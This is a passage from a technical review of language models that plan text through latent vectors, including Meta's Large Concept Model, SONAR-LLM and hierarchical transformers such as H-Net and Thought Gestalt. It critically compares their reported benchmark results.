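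The writing tests do use generated plans. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged endings for 200 four-sentence stories and preferred STAR-LDM's to those of the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL more than 70% of the time for both coherence and commonsense reasoning. STAR-LDM's advantage in language quality was smaller. On 64-token continuations of web pages, it scored 94.6 out of 100 for similarity to human text, compared with 85.2 for GPT-2 Large and 85.5 for the 1-billion-parameter Pythia.

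These results are promising, but STAR-LDM had trained on about 16 billion tokens of recent web text that standard GPT-2 had not seen. The comparison did not include a GPT-2 Large with the same extra training but no plan, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from planning. The continuations were also shorter than most paragraphs.

### Other recent designs

*Rethinking the Roles of Diffusion and Decoding* (2026) extends latent planning to a sequence of blocks. A flow model, which is similar to a diffusion model, generates a small number of vectors together, and a decoder writes the tokens within each block one at a time. There are far fewer vectors than tokens, so each refinement step processes much less than it would in a model that denoises the whole text.

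Other work concentrates on reasoning. In *Latent-DARM* (2026), one language model plans by diffusion over tokens, and a small network passes its hidden states directly to a second model, which writes the answer from the plan and the question. This avoids turning the plan into words and back. *Latent Chain-of-Thought as Planning* (2026) separates the planner from the decoder more strictly, since the decoder writes each step from only the current group of latent vectors, without the question or the earlier steps. The planner doesn't use diffusion and always produces the same vectors for a given question, so any variety comes from the decoder, whereas in PLANNER it comes from the diffusion model.

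*Planned Diffusion* (2025) swaps the two roles. An ordinary token-by-token process writes a short plan that divides the answer into parts, and diffusion then fills in the parts in parallel. Its main aim is speed, and it ran 1.27 times as fast as ordinary generation.

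## Language models that predict sentence embeddings

PLANNER and STAR-LDM plan a passage as vectors and then write it. Meta's Large Concept Model (LCM) does all of its language modelling in vectors. It predicts an embedding of the next sentence, which a separate decoder turns into words. In *Large Concept Models*, Barrault, Duquenne and colleagues (2024) call the unit of prediction a concept, which in their experiments is a sentence. People preparing a talk usually plan the flow of ideas but not the exact words, and Barrault and colleagues expect a model with a similar explicit hierarchy to write more coherent long texts.

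### From sentences to vectors and back

The LCM relies on SONAR, a sentence encoder and decoder that Meta had released a year earlier. *SONAR* (2023) presents it as a single vector space for text and speech in many languages. The text version covers 200 languages. *Text Simplification with Sentence Embeddings* (2025) outlines how it works. The encoder and decoder start from the weights of a translation model. The encoder averages its hidden states over all the tokens of a sentence to produce one vector. The decoder learns to translate the sentence from this vector alone, or to restore the original when the encoder received a corrupted copy. A further loss penalizes squared distances between the vectors of sentences with the same meaning, which brings them close together across languages.

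The LCM generates text in four steps:

1. A program splits the text so far into sentences and cuts any that are longer than 200 characters.
2. The SONAR encoder turns each sentence into a vector of 1,024 numbers.
3. The LCM takes the sequence of vectors and predicts the next one. It adds this vector to the sequence and repeats the step.
4. The SONAR decoder turns each predicted vector into a sentence, in any language it supports.

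Every training document ends with the sentence "End of text." Generation stops when a predicted vector is close enough to the vector for that sentence or to the previous predicted vector.

Training on this task updates only the LCM, while the SONAR encoder and decoder stay fixed. The decoder has no access to the earlier text, so information from that text can reach each new sentence only through the sentence's vector.

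Like PLANNER's vectors, SONAR's preserve most of the exact wording, and they take up 15 to 20 times as much storage as the text. Barrault and colleagues acknowledge that this detail makes it hard for the LCM to learn general patterns in how sentences follow one another, because a vector that keeps every name and number is nearly unique to its sentence. More abstract vectors would recur more often but lose details that the text needs. The basic LCM also plans only one sentence at a time and has no representation of a paragraph.

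### Why regression fails

The simplest LCM is a transformer that outputs a vector and learns by regression, which means minimizing the squared distance to the true next vector. Suppose that e is the vector of the next sentence, which varies even for a fixed context, and that μ is its mean. For any prediction v,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert v - e \rVert^2 = \lVert v - \mu \rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\lVert e - \mu \rVert^2$$

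The second term does not depend on v, so the best prediction is v = μ, the average of all the plausible next sentences.

Averages of SONAR vectors often decode to proper sentences, but these can have a meaning that neither original had. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), for example, averaging "I like to run in the park" and "I like to walk in the library" gives "I like to walk in the park." In another of its examples, averaging a review that praises the food and service with one that calls the food terrible and the service slow gives a review with excellent food and slow service. Each example averages two sentences with the same structure, whereas the first paragraph of a letter may have thousands of plausible next sentences with little in common.

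The measurements fit this explanation. On general web text, the regression model's vectors were closer to the true ones than a diffusion model's were (a distance of 0.204 against 0.265). But when Barrault and colleagues decoded the vectors into sentences and encoded those sentences again, the distance was 0.261 for both models. The regression model's original vectors were close to the true ones but didn't represent real sentences. Barrault and colleagues also measured how much the ten preceding sentences helped GPT-2 predict each sentence the models produced. The gain per token was 1.134 for the diffusion model and −0.105 for the regression model, whose sentences had no detectable connection to their context.

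### Diffusion and quantized versions

Because diffusion avoids this averaging, Barrault and colleagues built two diffusion models. The one-tower version uses a single 32-layer transformer to process the earlier sentences and remove the noise. During training, its input alternates between clean and noisy vectors. Each position can attend only to the clean vectors before it, so the model can be trained on every sentence of a document at once.

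The two-tower version splits these jobs between two networks. A 5-layer contextualizer processes the earlier vectors, and a 13-layer denoiser uses its output to refine the new vector over 40 steps. This version needs less memory for long texts.

The quantized version builds the vector from one entry in each of 64 codebooks, which have 8,192 entries each. The first entry gives a rough approximation, and each later one corrects part of the remaining error. A sentence therefore takes 64 × 13 = 832 bits, far more than the 9 or 10 bits of a typical planning code. Even so, sentences decoded from the quantized vectors reached only about 70% of the reconstruction score of those decoded from the original vectors. One variant of the model predicts the number of the next entry, and another predicts a vector and picks an entry near it.

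Barrault and colleagues trained each version, with about 1.6 billion parameters, on educational web pages, then fine-tuned it to write stories from instructions. For comparison, they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Llama on the same data. The table gives the stories' overlap with reference stories (ROUGE-L, out of 100) and a coherence score from 0 to 1. The coherence score comes from a network trained to tell real documents from copies with shuffled sentences.

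| Model | ROUGE-L | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | 23.69 | 0.482 |
| Diffusion, one tower | 33.40 | 0.968 |
| Diffusion, two towers | 33.64 | 0.938 |
| Quantized, predicts a vector | 30.87 | 0.847 |
| Quantized, predicts an entry | 28.01 | 0.704 |
| Small Llama | 34.88 | 0.984 |

Diffusion solved most of the problem with regression, but the ordinary model was still slightly better on both measures, with fewer parameters and no pretrained sentence encoder. Barrault and colleagues describe the diffusion models as on par with the ordinary model for coherence. They adjusted the coherence scale so that clearly coherent documents score close to 1, which makes small differences hard to interpret.

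Some of the apparent coherence on web text may also come from repetition. Barrault and colleagues measured how similar each predicted sentence was to the closest earlier sentence in the text, and did the same for the true next sentence. Both diffusion models' predictions were more than twice as similar to an earlier sentence as the true sentences were. Repetition also raises the GPT-2 measure, because a sentence that restates an earlier one is easy to predict from its context.

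### The 7-billion-parameter model

Barrault and colleagues then trained a two-tower model with 7 billion parameters on 2.7 trillion tokens, or about 142 billion sentences, and fine-tuned it to follow instructions. They tested it on summarizing news articles and on expanding summaries into long texts. The table compares it with Llama-3.1-8B. Fluency is the average probability a classifier assigns to a sentence being acceptable English.

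| Task | ROUGE-L, LCM | ROUGE-L, Llama | Fluency, LCM | Fluency, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, CNN DailyMail | 36.47 | 34.97 | 0.767 | 0.973 |
| Summaries, XSum | 23.71 | 20.35 | 0.683 | 0.941 |
| Expansion, CNN DailyMail | 30.85 | 37.76 | 0.474 | 0.844 |
| Expansion, XSum | 23.82 | 28.84 | 0.603 | 0.898 |

The LCM's summaries overlapped more with human-written ones but were much less fluent. Barrault and colleagues suggest that automatic judges may favour text from ordinary language models, since the human summaries on CNN DailyMail scored 0.850 for fluency, also below Llama. But on XSum the human summaries scored 0.987, above every model, so this can't explain the LCM's 0.683. Another classifier estimated whether a summary captures the article's main ideas. On CNN DailyMail, the LCM scored 0.459, Llama 0.692 and the human summaries 0.586.

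Expansion is a better test of planning than summarization, because the model has to produce and order the content itself instead of taking both from a news article. The LCM did worse on expansion in both overlap with the original article and fluency. Overlap is a poor measure of quality for this task, since a good expansion need not match the article, but the low fluency is a clearer weakness. Barrault and colleagues attribute the low overlap partly to the SONAR decoder, which tends to paraphrase because it was trained to translate.

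The LCM also scored well below Llama when summarizing documents of about 5,000 words. For summaries a twentieth as long as the document, its ROUGE-L score was 26.88, compared with 37.67 for Llama, but it beat the 7-billion-parameter versions of Gemma (25.21) and Mistral (21.36).

The LCM's clearest success was summarizing news in other languages. It had trained only on English but could do this in any language that SONAR supports. On the six languages that both models officially support, it averaged 20.2, compared with 19.7 for Llama. It also scored above 20 in Burmese, Hausa, Welsh and Southern Pashto, which Llama does not officially support. This ability comes from SONAR's shared embedding space, so it provides little evidence about planning.

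A forum summary, *Distillation of Meta's Large Concept Models Paper*, criticizes the lack of standard benchmarks such as MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. Barrault and colleagues chose generation tasks because they regard long text as the main challenge for the LCM. They also concede that next-token training compares the correct token directly with every alternative, which helps ordinary models with multiple-choice questions, code and mathematics, and that the diffusion loss makes no such comparison.

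### Fragile vectors

A predicted vector is never exactly right, so the decoder has to cope with small errors. Barrault and colleagues call a sentence fragile if a small change to its vector greatly changes the decoded text. To measure this, they mix the sentence's vector x (after rescaling) with random noise ε:

$$x_{\alpha} = \sqrt{1 - \alpha}\; x + \sqrt{\alpha}\; \epsilon$$

They decode the result, score its similarity to the original sentence, and average the scores over many noise levels α between 0 and 1. Fragility is the negative of this average. One version of the score compares the words, and another uses an unrelated encoder to compare the meaning.

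Barrault and colleagues measured the fragility of 50 million pieces of text at nine noise levels. Similarity in wording fell faster than similarity in meaning, so some of the changes were only paraphrases. Long sentences were much more fragile than short ones, and they consider anything over 250 characters extremely challenging for SONAR and the LCM. The most fragile 5% was largely links, references, identification codes, numbers and text in mixed languages. Short technical phrases could also be more fragile than everyday phrases of the same length.

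SONAR can usually encode and decode such text well when the vector is exact, but errors can appear when a model has to predict the vector. If the LCM's prediction for "I would like a full refund of the £40 I paid" is slightly off, the decoder may write the same request with £14 instead of £40, and the sentence would still look normal.

Barrault and colleagues fine-tuned the English decoder on vectors with added noise, and its text then changed more slowly as the noise increased. It also decoded exact vectors better, and its reconstruction score on web text rose from 75.7 to 87.5 out of 100. Giving fragile sentences less weight in the LCM's training made the model slightly better at telling the true next sentence from others, but its sentences fitted their context slightly less well by the GPT-2 measure.

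### The paragraph-planning experiment

Barrault and colleagues also tried adding a level of planning above the sentence. In the full design, the LCM writes sentence vectors until it predicts a "break" vector, which marks the end of a paragraph or topic. A second model, the large planning model, then produces a plan for the next paragraph, and the LCM continues from this plan and the earlier sentences.

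They tested a simpler version in which a single model predicts the sentences, the breaks and the plans. Each plan is one SONAR vector that stands for a short description of the paragraph's topic. They call this model the Large Planning Concept Model (LPCM). For the refund letter, it might produce the vectors for this sequence:

- "I ordered a desk lamp."
- "It was due on 3 March but arrived on 17 March."
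- a paragraph break
- the plan "The customer wants a full refund because the birthday present came late."
- "The lamp was a present for a birthday on 5 March, so it came too late to be of use."
- "I would like a full refund of the £40 I paid."

The training texts had no plans and often no usable paragraph breaks, so a program divided them into paragraphs of fewer than ten sentences, and Llama-3.1-8B described the topic of each one. The model was instructed to write at most one sentence, in as few words as possible, without being generic. For a passage in which an enemy of Superman's wrecks a neighbourhood to challenge him, a good description would say that the old enemy has appeared and challenged him, rather than just "Superman". This produced about 320 million paragraphs with descriptions.

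For comparison, Barrault and colleagues trained a one-tower LCM without breaks or plans. It was the same size as the LPCM and was trained on the same texts for the same number of steps. They then trained both models to follow instructions and had them write stories. Llama-3.1-8B rated the coherence of each story from 0 to 5, without access to the breaks and plans. The LPCM averaged 2.82 ± 0.62 and the ordinary LCM 2.74 ± 0.70.

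The difference is statistically significant at the 99.9% level, but it is very small. If the ± figures are standard deviations across stories, as seems likely, the pooled standard deviation is about 0.66 and the gain is

$$\frac{2.82 - 2.74}{0.66} \approx 0.12$$

standard deviations. With normally distributed scores, a random LPCM story would beat a random story from the other model about 53% of the time. Both averages are also below 3, the score that the judge's instructions define as "moderately coherent".

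The judge, Llama-3.1-8B, is another weakness. Its agreement with human ratings was moderate (0.48 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so readers may not notice a difference of 0.08 points. It also wrote the topic descriptions, which the LPCM learned from and the other model never saw. This could have raised the LPCM's score for reasons unrelated to planning.

The comparison also does not separate the effect of the plan's content from the plan's other effects. As with planning tokens, some of the gain could come from extra computation or from marking where a paragraph starts. A control that replaced every plan with the same vector would have tested this. Barrault and colleagues do not report changing a plan to see whether the paragraph changed with it. The plan is not a bottleneck, because the model can also use all the earlier sentences.

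### SONAR-LLM

Diffusion makes the LCM slow to generate each vector and leaves it without a probability for each sentence. Dragunov, Rahmatullaev and colleagues (2025), in *SONAR-LLM*, went back to predicting the vector in one step but replaced the squared-error loss. Their model predicts a vector $\hat e_t$ for sentence t, and the fixed SONAR decoder uses it to assign a probability to each token of the true sentence:

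$$L = -\sum_t \sum_i \log p_{\text{decoder}}\big(s_{t,i} \mid \hat e_t,\, s_{t,<i}\big)$$

Here $s_{t,i}$ is token i of sentence t. The gradient passes back through the frozen decoder and updates only the model that predicts the vector. The loss does not penalize a predicted vector for being far from the true one in SONAR's space, as long as the decoder would write the right words from it.

This removes the pull towards the average, but it may also make the vector less of a plan. Suppose the next sentence is equally likely to request a refund or a replacement. A diffusion LCM picks one when it generates the vector. SONAR-LLM always produces the same vector for the same context, and the best vector under this loss would let the decoder write either request with probability 0.5. The decoder would then choose between them as it writes the sentence.

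Dragunov and colleagues trained ordinary models, SONAR-LLM and both kinds of LCM on TinyStories, a collection of very simple children's stories, at five sizes and with three training runs for each. GPT-4o rated stories that the models continued from two given sentences. These are the average scores at the largest size, nominally 900 million parameters:

| Model | Grammar | Creativity | Coherence | Plot |
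|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary token model | 9.1 | 6.2 | 8.1 | 7.0 |
| SONAR-LLM | 7.1 | 5.2 | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| LCM, diffusion | 3.9 | 5.0 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| LCM, regression | 2.1 | 3.0 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

The ordinary model was much better than SONAR-LLM, which was much better than the LCMs. But when the models wrote only the third sentence of a story, SONAR-LLM and the ordinary model both scored 39.4 on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with the real sentence. This suggests that SONAR-LLM's problems build up over several sentences, where a planning model should have an advantage.

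The diffusion LCM did far worse here, relative to an ordinary model, than in Meta's own comparison. Dragunov and colleagues used Meta's code but smaller models, different data and a different judge, so this is a partial replication. They tried two learning rates for each kind of model, but it is unclear how much they tuned other settings that diffusion models depend on, such as the amount of starting noise. Meta's coherence score mainly measures whether sentences are in a natural order, so it could miss faults that GPT-4o penalizes.

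To see how the models improve with size, Dragunov and colleagues fitted the loss on held-out stories to the curve

$$L(N) = a N^{-\alpha} + b$$

where N is the number of trainable parameters and b is the loss that remains however large the model gets. The exponent α was 0.724 for the ordinary model, 0.596 for SONAR-LLM, 0.525 for the regression LCM and 0.515 for the diffusion LCM. Doubling the parameters therefore removes about 39% of the reducible loss for the ordinary model, 34% for SONAR-LLM and 30% for the LCMs. The remaining loss b was 1.04 for the ordinary model and 1.70 for SONAR-LLM. (The LCMs use other loss functions, so their values of b can't be compared with these.)

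According to the fitted curve, SONAR-LLM's loss at 700 million trainable parameters is within about 0.02 of the limit it approaches as the model grows. If both models' losses are measured over the same tokens, making SONAR-LLM larger would not close the gap between them on this dataset. TinyStories is much simpler than ordinary text, so the curves may look quite different on ordinary text.

Dragunov and colleagues also trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on a broader mix of text and tested them on news summaries. On XSum, SONAR-LLM scored 18.5 on ROUGE-L, compared with 20.2 for the ordinary model and 12.0 for the diffusion LCM. On CNN DailyMail, where summaries copy more from the article, the scores were 15.5, 19.3 and 10.1, in the same order.

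After fine-tuning on a task that requires finding an exact number in a long text, SONAR-LLM gave the right number 21.6% of the time with a fixed decoder and 41% when the decoder was trained too. Training the decoder did not improve the summaries. Part of the trouble with numbers therefore comes from how the decoder turns the vectors into text, but even the trained decoder got most of the numbers wrong.

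### Images, video and a return to tokens

Because the LCM works only with vectors, it can in principle continue from anything an encoder can place in SONAR's space. Qiu, Duquenne and Schwenk (2026), in *Unified Vision–Language Modeling via Concept Space Alignment*, extended the space to images and video. Their encoder, v-SONAR, adds a small network to an existing vision model. They trained both so that the vector for an image or video is close to the SONAR vector for its caption. They trained first on 12 million images, then on 2 million videos with machine-written captions, and finally on 200,000 videos whose captions people had checked.

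Without further training, the 7-billion-parameter LCM could describe videos. On one captioning benchmark it scored 25.5 on ROUGE-L, while the best vision-language model with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored 27.4. It was further behind on summaries of videos lasting several minutes (21.5 against 29.1). Those summaries were better when the LCM received the video vectors directly than when Qiu and colleagues first decoded the vectors into captions and encoded the captions again, so decoding a vector into words can lose useful information.

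Qiu and colleagues also fine-tuned the LCM on vision tasks to make v-LCM. It outperformed the other models on three sets of questions about videos, scoring 63.6 on one of them against 53.7 for the next best model. It did poorly on questions about images of documents (34.1 against 57.4 for the best model). On tasks in 62 languages, it beat two competing models in every language except Dutch. The training and test questions came from the same collection, which may have helped v-LCM. These tasks mostly call for short answers or descriptions, so they don't test whether predicting sentence vectors makes long text more coherent.

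Qiu and colleagues found SONAR itself to be a limitation. Its vectors are crowded into a small region, which makes it harder to place new kinds of input accurately. Its successor, OmniSONAR, spreads its vectors out far more and has a 6.1% error rate when matching translations among deliberately similar sentences, compared with 15.3% for SONAR.

*Omnilingual SONAR* (Janeiro, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) presents OmniSONAR and a language model built on it, Spectrum. Spectrum takes in documents as sentence vectors but writes its answers one token at a time, using Llama 3.2 3B as the decoder. In a preliminary test, a version of the model reconstructed 100 documents, averaging 6,725 characters, from their sentence vectors with a score of 99.7 out of 100. So a sequence of exact vectors can preserve nearly all of a text's wording. The LCM has the harder task of predicting such vectors for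 sentences that haven't been written yet, which Spectrum does not do when it answers.

Spectrum, Meta's follow-up to the LCM, learns to predict the next sentence's vector in the first stage of its training. Janeiro and colleagues got better results in this stage when they trained the model to pick out the true vector from among others than when they minimized squared error. But this stage only prepares the part of the model that processes the input. Spectrum writes each sentence without first predicting a vector for it, so it keeps the LCM's multilingual input but not its explicit plans.

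*Latent Reasoning via Sentence Embedding Prediction* adapts pretrained language models to reason by predicting one sentence embedding after another. On mathematics, logic, commonsense and planning tasks, the adapted models were competitive with written chains of thought and used about half the computation on average. *Hierarchical Latent Prediction for Language Models* (2026) criticizes the LCM and similar models for needing special decoding procedures. It predicts latent vectors only as an extra training signal for a model that generates tokens in the ordinary way.

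## Hierarchical transformers with chunk or sentence modules

Hierarchical transformers learn their larger units together with the rest of the model, whereas the Large Concept Model relies on a sentence encoder and decoder that stay fixed while it trains. Hierarchical transformers have a module that works on chunks or sentences, but they still write one token at a time. Most of their designers wanted to predict the next token more accurately or with less compute. Several also describe the chunk or sentence module as where the model reasons about concepts, which raises the question of whether it holds a plan.

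### The common structure

Most of these models have four parts:

1. A local encoder computes a hidden state for every token. Some models use bytes instead (an English letter takes one byte).
2. A pooling step turns the hidden states in each chunk into one vector, for example by averaging them.
3. A global module, usually the largest part, processes the sequence of chunk vectors.
4. A local decoder combines the global module's output with the token-level hidden states and predicts the next token.

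These models are trained mainly to predict the next token. Nobody specifies what a chunk vector should represent, and unlike SONAR's sentence vectors, chunk vectors have no separate decoder that can turn them into words.

The global module saves computation because attention compares every position with every other, so its cost grows with the square of the length. For a text of 8,192 tokens, one layer makes this many comparisons:

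| Unit | Units in the text | Comparisons per layer | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 8,192 | 67.1 million | – |
| Chunk of 4 tokens | 2,048 | 4.2 million | 16-fold |
| Sentence of 20 tokens | about 410 | 0.17 million | 400-fold |

Models that attend only to earlier positions make about half as many comparisons, which leaves the ratios unchanged. Attention within the units adds only about 33,000 comparisons for the chunks (2,048 × 4²) and 164,000 for the sentences (410 × 20²).

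These savings apply only to layers that work on the shorter sequence. If half of a model's layers still use full attention over tokens, total attention computation falls by 47% with chunks of four and by just under 50% with sentences, so the larger unit saves little more. The rest of a layer's computation grows in proportion to length, so it falls only 4-fold or 20-fold. Designers often use the saved computation for a larger global module. Two models that use equal computation may then have very different numbers of parameters, which complicates many of the comparisons below.

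### Fixed chunks

The earliest of these designs use fixed-size chunks. *Hierarchical Transformers Are More Efficient Language Models* (2021) introduced Hourglass, which reached a lower perplexity than an ordinary transformer for the same computation. The paper also identified fixed-size groups as a problem and suggested pooling that adapts to the text. MegaByte (2023) applied a similar structure to bytes and Block Transformer (2024) applied it to tokens, both mainly for efficiency. In these two models, the local decoder receives information about earlier blocks through the global module's vector for the current block.

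ContextLM is a more recent design with fixed chunks. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Context-level Language Modeling by Learning Predictive Context Embeddings*, divide text into chunks of four tokens and average the hidden states in each to get a vector $c_k$. A two-layer network, the context predictor, then predicts a vector for the next chunk from the earlier ones:

$$\hat c_k = P(c_0, \dots, c_{k-1})$$

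The model adds $\hat c_k$ to the hidden states it uses to predict each of the four tokens in chunk k. In the refund letter, it might compute one vector just before writing "a full refund of" and use that vector for all four words. The decoder can also attend to every earlier token.

The only training loss is next-token cross-entropy. Because $\hat c_k$ affects four predictions, its error signal is the sum of theirs:

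$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat c_k} = \sum_{j \in \text{chunk } k} \frac{\partial L_j}{\partial \hat c_k}$$

This favors representations in the predictor that help with the whole chunk. Models trained with next-concept prediction have a separate target for this vector, but ContextLM does not.

Dai and colleagues compared ContextLM with GPT-2 models that had two extra layers to match ContextLM's parameter count. They measured perplexity on OpenWebText and average accuracy over nine benchmarks, with no examples in the prompt.

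| GPT-2 size before additions | Perplexity, matched GPT-2 | Perplexity, ContextLM | Accuracy, matched GPT-2 | Accuracy, ContextLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 21.61 | 20.68 | 38.0% | 39.1% |
| 355 million | 17.87 | 17.03 | 41.0% | 41.9% |
| 774 million | 16.18 | 15.41 | 42.4% | 43.9% |
| 1.5 billion | 15.14 | 14.60 | 43.2% | 45.0% |

The gains are consistent, so the extra parameters alone don't explain them. In a second set of experiments, which used the Pythia family of models trained on 300 billion tokens, the gains were much smaller for larger models. Perplexity fell from 18.27 to 14.96 at 70 million parameters but only from 7.26 to 7.16 at 1.4 billion. The Pythia baselines lacked the two extra layers, which are a proportionally bigger addition to a small model, so the difference in size may explain part of why small models gained more.

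Two other tests suggest that the vector works at a very local level. With computation held roughly constant, chunks of 4 did better than chunks of 8 or 16. Adding the vector worked best before the first of the 12 layers in the small GPT-2, where the predictor's inputs were averages of token embeddings that no layer had processed.

### Learned boundaries

A fixed chunk can end in the middle of a word or phrase. Byte Latent Transformer (2024) avoids this by using a separate, pretrained model to estimate how uncertain the next byte is, and it merges predictable bytes into longer chunks. Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025), in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, train the boundaries together with the rest of the model. Their design, H-Net, compares neighbouring hidden states after multiplying them by learned matrices, which gives vectors $q_t$ and $k_{t-1}$:

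$$p_t = \frac{1}{2}\big(1 - \cos(q_t, k_{t-1})\big)$$

If $p_t$ is at least 0.5, a new chunk starts at position t. Two similar neighbours give a low score and stay together.

A model trained only to predict the next byte might put a boundary everywhere and save no computation, or almost nowhere and lose information. H-Net therefore adds a small ratio loss:

$$L_{\text{ratio}} = \frac{N}{N-1}\big[(N-1)FG + (1-F)(1-G)\big]$$

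Here N is the target chunk length, F is the share of positions that are boundaries, and G is the average of $p_t$. With N = 4, the loss is 1 when F and G are both 1/4, 1.33 when both are 0, and 4 when both are 1. Because a yes-or-no boundary gives no gradient, H-Net also blends the global output for an uncertain chunk with the output for the previous chunk.

Hwang and colleagues trained all their models on the same data with about the same computation per byte. The table shows results at the smaller of two scales. Bits per byte measures prediction error independently of the unit, and lower is better.

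| Model | Bytes per chunk or token | Parameters | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer on tokens | 4.6 | 760 million | 0.756 |
| H-Net, fixed groups of six bytes | 6.0 | 850 million | 0.780 |
| H-Net, boundaries at spaces | 6.0 | 850 million | 0.755 |
| H-Net, learned boundaries | 4.8 | 680 million | 0.755 |
| H-Net, two levels of learned boundaries | 7.0 | 870 million | 0.743 |

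The second and third rows have the same number of parameters and the same average chunk length, so comparing them shows clearly that the placement of boundaries matters. On English text, learned boundaries did no better than cutting at spaces, and they mostly fell at spaces anyway. On Chinese, which doesn't put spaces between words, the two-level H-Net did clearly better than the version that uses spaces (0.703 against 0.748).

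The two-level H-Net also beat the ordinary transformer at the larger scale, scoring 0.715 against the transformer's 0.730, but it had 1.6 billion parameters and the transformer had 1.3 billion. A one-level H-Net with 1.3 billion parameters scored 0.728, almost the same as the transformer. Even the second level's units are mostly words or short phrases such as "the backbone", so H-Net comes closer to replacing the tokenizer than to adding a level for sentences.

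*Dynamic Large Concept Models* (2025) applies a similar method to tokens, grouping an average of about four into each concept. Its model, DLCM, trains with next-token cross-entropy plus a compression loss like H-Net's. The global module has 16 of the model's 32 layers, and they are twice as wide as the others. The decoder can attend to the concepts formed so far.

The main comparison in *Dynamic Large Concept Models* (DLCM) is weaker than it first appears. The paper calls the baseline parameter-matched, but the baseline has 1.3 billion parameters and DLCM has 2.3 billion. The two models need roughly the same amount of computation to run. The paper reports an average over 12 benchmarks of 43.92% for DLCM and 41.23% for the baseline, a gain of 2.69 points. But the 12 individual scores listed for DLCM average 42.24%, which reduces the gain to 1.01 points.

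The boundaries were also hard to control. In one test, a learned boundary predictor first compressed 8,192 tokens to about 2,000 concepts, then gradually added boundaries until there were about 4,300 concepts. A simpler rule based on the similarity of neighbouring hidden states stayed near 2,000. DLCM outpredicted the baseline mainly at the beginnings and ends of concepts, and it did worse on some tokens in the middle.

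*ConceptMoE* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) criticizes both comparisons for letting the number of parameters vary. It uses a mixture of experts, a model with many subnetworks that activates only some of them for each input. Merging tokens saves computation, which the model can use to activate more subnetworks without adding any. With total parameters and computation matched (excluding attention's comparisons between tokens), merging tokens improved the language pretraining results by 0.9 points. This is better evidence for chunking than DLCM's larger gain. *One Model, Multiple Compute Budgets* (2026) extends the method by training one model at several compression ratios.

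### Sentences as units

Borazjanizadeh and McClelland (2025), in *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts*, use whole sentences. Their Thought Gestalt model (TG) has no separate encoder, global module and decoder. One 12-layer transformer writes each sentence and also produces the vector that represents it:

1. A program splits the text into sentences of at most 64 tokens and marks where each one starts and ends.
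2. The model predicts the tokens of one sentence. Layers that attend to earlier tokens in the sentence alternate with layers that attend to a memory of previous sentences.
3. At the end-of-sentence marker, the model takes the hidden state from layer 7 and multiplies it by a learned matrix to get the sentence's vector.
4. The vector goes into the memory, which holds the latest 40. When the memory is full, the oldest vector drops out.

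The vector for the latest sentence also replaces the usual start-of-sentence embedding, so the first word of the next sentence has some context nearby. Forty sentences of about 25 tokens each cover about as much text as GPT-2's 1,024-token window. But TG cannot access the words of earlier sentences. After writing "It was due on 3 March but arrived on 17 March", it could use those dates later only if the vectors had preserved them.

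TG trains its sentence vectors only through the next-token loss on later sentences. When the model predicts "refund" in the second paragraph of the letter, the error passes back through the memory to the weights that produced the vectors for the first paragraph. Each of those vectors also depended on earlier ones, so the error can travel back to the first sentence in the memory's history. To limit this chain, Borazjanizadeh and McClelland at first cut the training documents into runs of at most 30 sentences, then raised the limit by 12 sentences every five passes through the data.

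With 30 million training tokens, blocking this learning signal raised perplexity from 29.8 to 35.0, worse than the 30.9 of an ordinary GPT-2. A memory of sentence vectors therefore hurt performance unless training shaped the vectors for later use.

They compared TG with GPT-2 models of the same size, trained on the same Wikipedia text. With 85 million parameters (not counting embeddings), TG had a lower perplexity at every amount of data from 12 to 50 million tokens. According to the fitted curves, GPT-2 would need 5–8% more data to match it. In a separate test with smaller models, GPT-2 would need 33–42% more parameters. The table combines the results for 50 million training tokens:

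| Parameters | GPT-2 perplexity | TG perplexity | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34 million | 104.8 | 97.7 | 6.8% |
| 1.3 million | 68.7 | 59.8 | 13.0% |
| 5.4 million | 42.4 | 37.8 | 10.8% |
| 21.3 million | 28.8 | 26.8 | 6.9% |
| 85 million | 24.0 | 23.2 | 3.3% |

The estimate of 33–42% comes from the first four rows. The advantage is smaller in the fifth, perhaps partly because 50 million tokens is very little data for a model of that size. Borazjanizadeh and McClelland acknowledge that all their experiments are far below the scale of current language models.

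Some of TG's gain comes from marking sentence boundaries. At 50 million tokens, GPT-2 with the same markers reached a perplexity of 23.7, which accounts for 0.3 of TG's 0.8-point improvement. At 20 million tokens, the marked GPT-2 had lower perplexity than TG (36.6 against 37.1). Replacing sentences with fixed spans of 25 to 75 tokens raised TG's perplexity to between 24.2 and 24.7, so the memory helped only when each vector represented a sentence.

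Compression also makes it harder for TG to copy words from the context, which GPT-2 can do directly. When a context stated that "the son of Michael is John" and the model had to complete the same statement, GPT-2 was therefore more confident of the right name. TG improved faster with more data when the question reversed the relation ("the father of John is"), but on average it still gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one.

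### Memory or plan

TG computes each sentence vector after it has written the sentence, so the vector for "It arrived on 17 March" is a record of that sentence, not a plan for it. In general, a global state computed from past text is a summary or memory. It counts as a plan only if training makes it determine text that the model has not yet written, or if an experiment shows that it does.

To count as training for an explicit plan, the loss should apply to a state that the model fixes before a particular stretch of text and uses throughout that stretch. Receiving gradients from later tokens isn't enough, because ordinary hidden states receive them too. For example, letters about late deliveries in the training data often go on to request refunds, so TG's vectors for the first paragraph of such a letter may well come to weakly indicate that a refund request is likely. That would be an implicit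 plan of the kind already found in standard models.

A bottleneck doesn't show that a model plans its next sentence either. Everything TG uses from earlier sentences passes through its memory, which forces the memory vectors to preserve useful information about those sentences but not to determine what the next one will say.

An experiment would have to separate these two roles. Replacing the vector for "It arrived on 17 March" with one for "It arrived broken" might change the request from a refund to a replacement, but changing the sentence itself could have the same effect. A test for a plan would change only the request that the state represents and leave the facts about the delivery intact.

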